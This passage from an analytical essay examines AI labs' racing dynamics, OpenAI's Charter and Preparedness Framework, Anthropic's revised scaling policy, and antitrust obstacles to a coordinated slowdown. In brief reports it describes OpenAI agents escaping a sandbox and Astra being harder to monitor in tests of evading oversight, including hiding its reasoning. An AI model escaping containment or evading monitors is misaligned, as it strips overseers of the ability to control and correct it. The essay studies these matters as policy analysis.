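One reason for the difference is that in the model, a disaster can happen only after someone has won, whereas OpenAI had a serious accident during the race and could learn from it. Another breach might also have driven away the security customers it was trying to attract. In addition, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for a model with critical abilities, so releasing Astra without them would have publicly violated the company's own policy.

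Competition may still have limited the delay. OpenAI launched Astra six days after it restarted the large run. According to Fried, OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. But it also said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. A company without close rivals might have waited until it had fixed the problem, but OpenAI has not said when it would have launched Astra without them.

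OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents escaped a sandbox again, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The second pause makes it harder to dismiss the August pause as a one-off gesture.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

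Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. The report was about *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves out the promise. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, and the promise was still in the Charter in late June 2026.

It would be hard to hold OpenAI to this promise because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and cares enough about safety. The suggested trigger is also unclear when developers are equally close to AGI. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, Anthropic would pass the numerical test, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not going to build it first. And if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise no longer has any effect, because no other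 project can come close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

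Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions limit its use, and requiring OpenAI to acknowledge a change publicly is useful because outsiders could then object. But if "more protective" means more protective than the careless rival, OpenAI could lower its standards considerably and still comply. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its public accounts of Astra's delay. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

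Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

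The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on what other developers do. The first two rows apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
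| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise closely resembles the result for fully informed teams, where only a large lead lets the leader be safe. It would have been of little use in November 2026, when OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best model in about a week. The second is more promising because it rewards rivals for being careful. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or reckless developer would keep it from applying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

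### The obstacles to slowing down together

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all be better off if they all slowed down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do.

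*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race too. Whether this is right depends on the size of the risk. If two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100 and both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one races, it wins the whole prize unless it causes a disaster. If a disaster means only losing the prize, racing alone is the better choice unless the chance of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 200, that threshold falls to one in six. Above the threshold, a developer would rather be careful, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

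In September, the heads of the four biggest developers seemed ready to try slowing down. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, all within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei later wrote that the US government did not have to take part in talks between companies, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

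Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the statements of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

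US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, not similar decisions that each makes separately, so the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. Public statements of support are weak evidence of one. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because company lawyers may advise against the detailed exchanges that a verified slowdown would need. It could also complicate the promise in OpenAI's Charter, since agreeing to stop competing with a rival may violate antitrust law.

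In September, a waiver allowing AI companies to collaborate looked unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wanted American developers to stay ahead of China. Chinese models were only a few months behind, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for long.

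The public agreement had no obvious effect on releases. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models about a week apart in November, two months after their leaders endorsed a slower pace. They might have released more without that endorsement, but outsiders cannot verify this.

### The case for rivalry

Supporters of competition can point out that it gets useful tools to the public sooner and at lower prices. The four subscribers make a version of this argument and say that private agreements between companies are a poor way to control a dangerous technology. Altman says that power could end up with a few companies if people do not have access to AI. In a blog post that Euronews quotes, he compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

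Early release may also expose faults while they are still small. Under what Altman calls "iterative deployment", developers release each new level of AI so that society can understand it and adapt before the next. His example is GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI hesitated to publish because of a worry he now calls misplaced. The method works well for faults that users can discover and developers can fix, but it is much less reassuring about a single failure that nobody can undo. The Hugging Face breach also shows that a developer can find a serious fault in testing, without releasing the model.

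"Race" may also be the wrong word for a market in which several companies do well. The lead on the Epoch index has changed hands often, and no company that lost it left the market. Customers buy different models for different jobs, and a company that comes second by a month loses some sales but survives. On this view, the winner-takes-all contest described by Armstrong and colleagues overstates the stakes of any one launch.

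The idea of a shared market describes 2026 better than the race model does, but that would change if automated AI research let a small lead keep growing. Teams that share a market are still tempted to cut corners. In the 2020 model, a careless team that escapes detection gets a larger share than a careful one.
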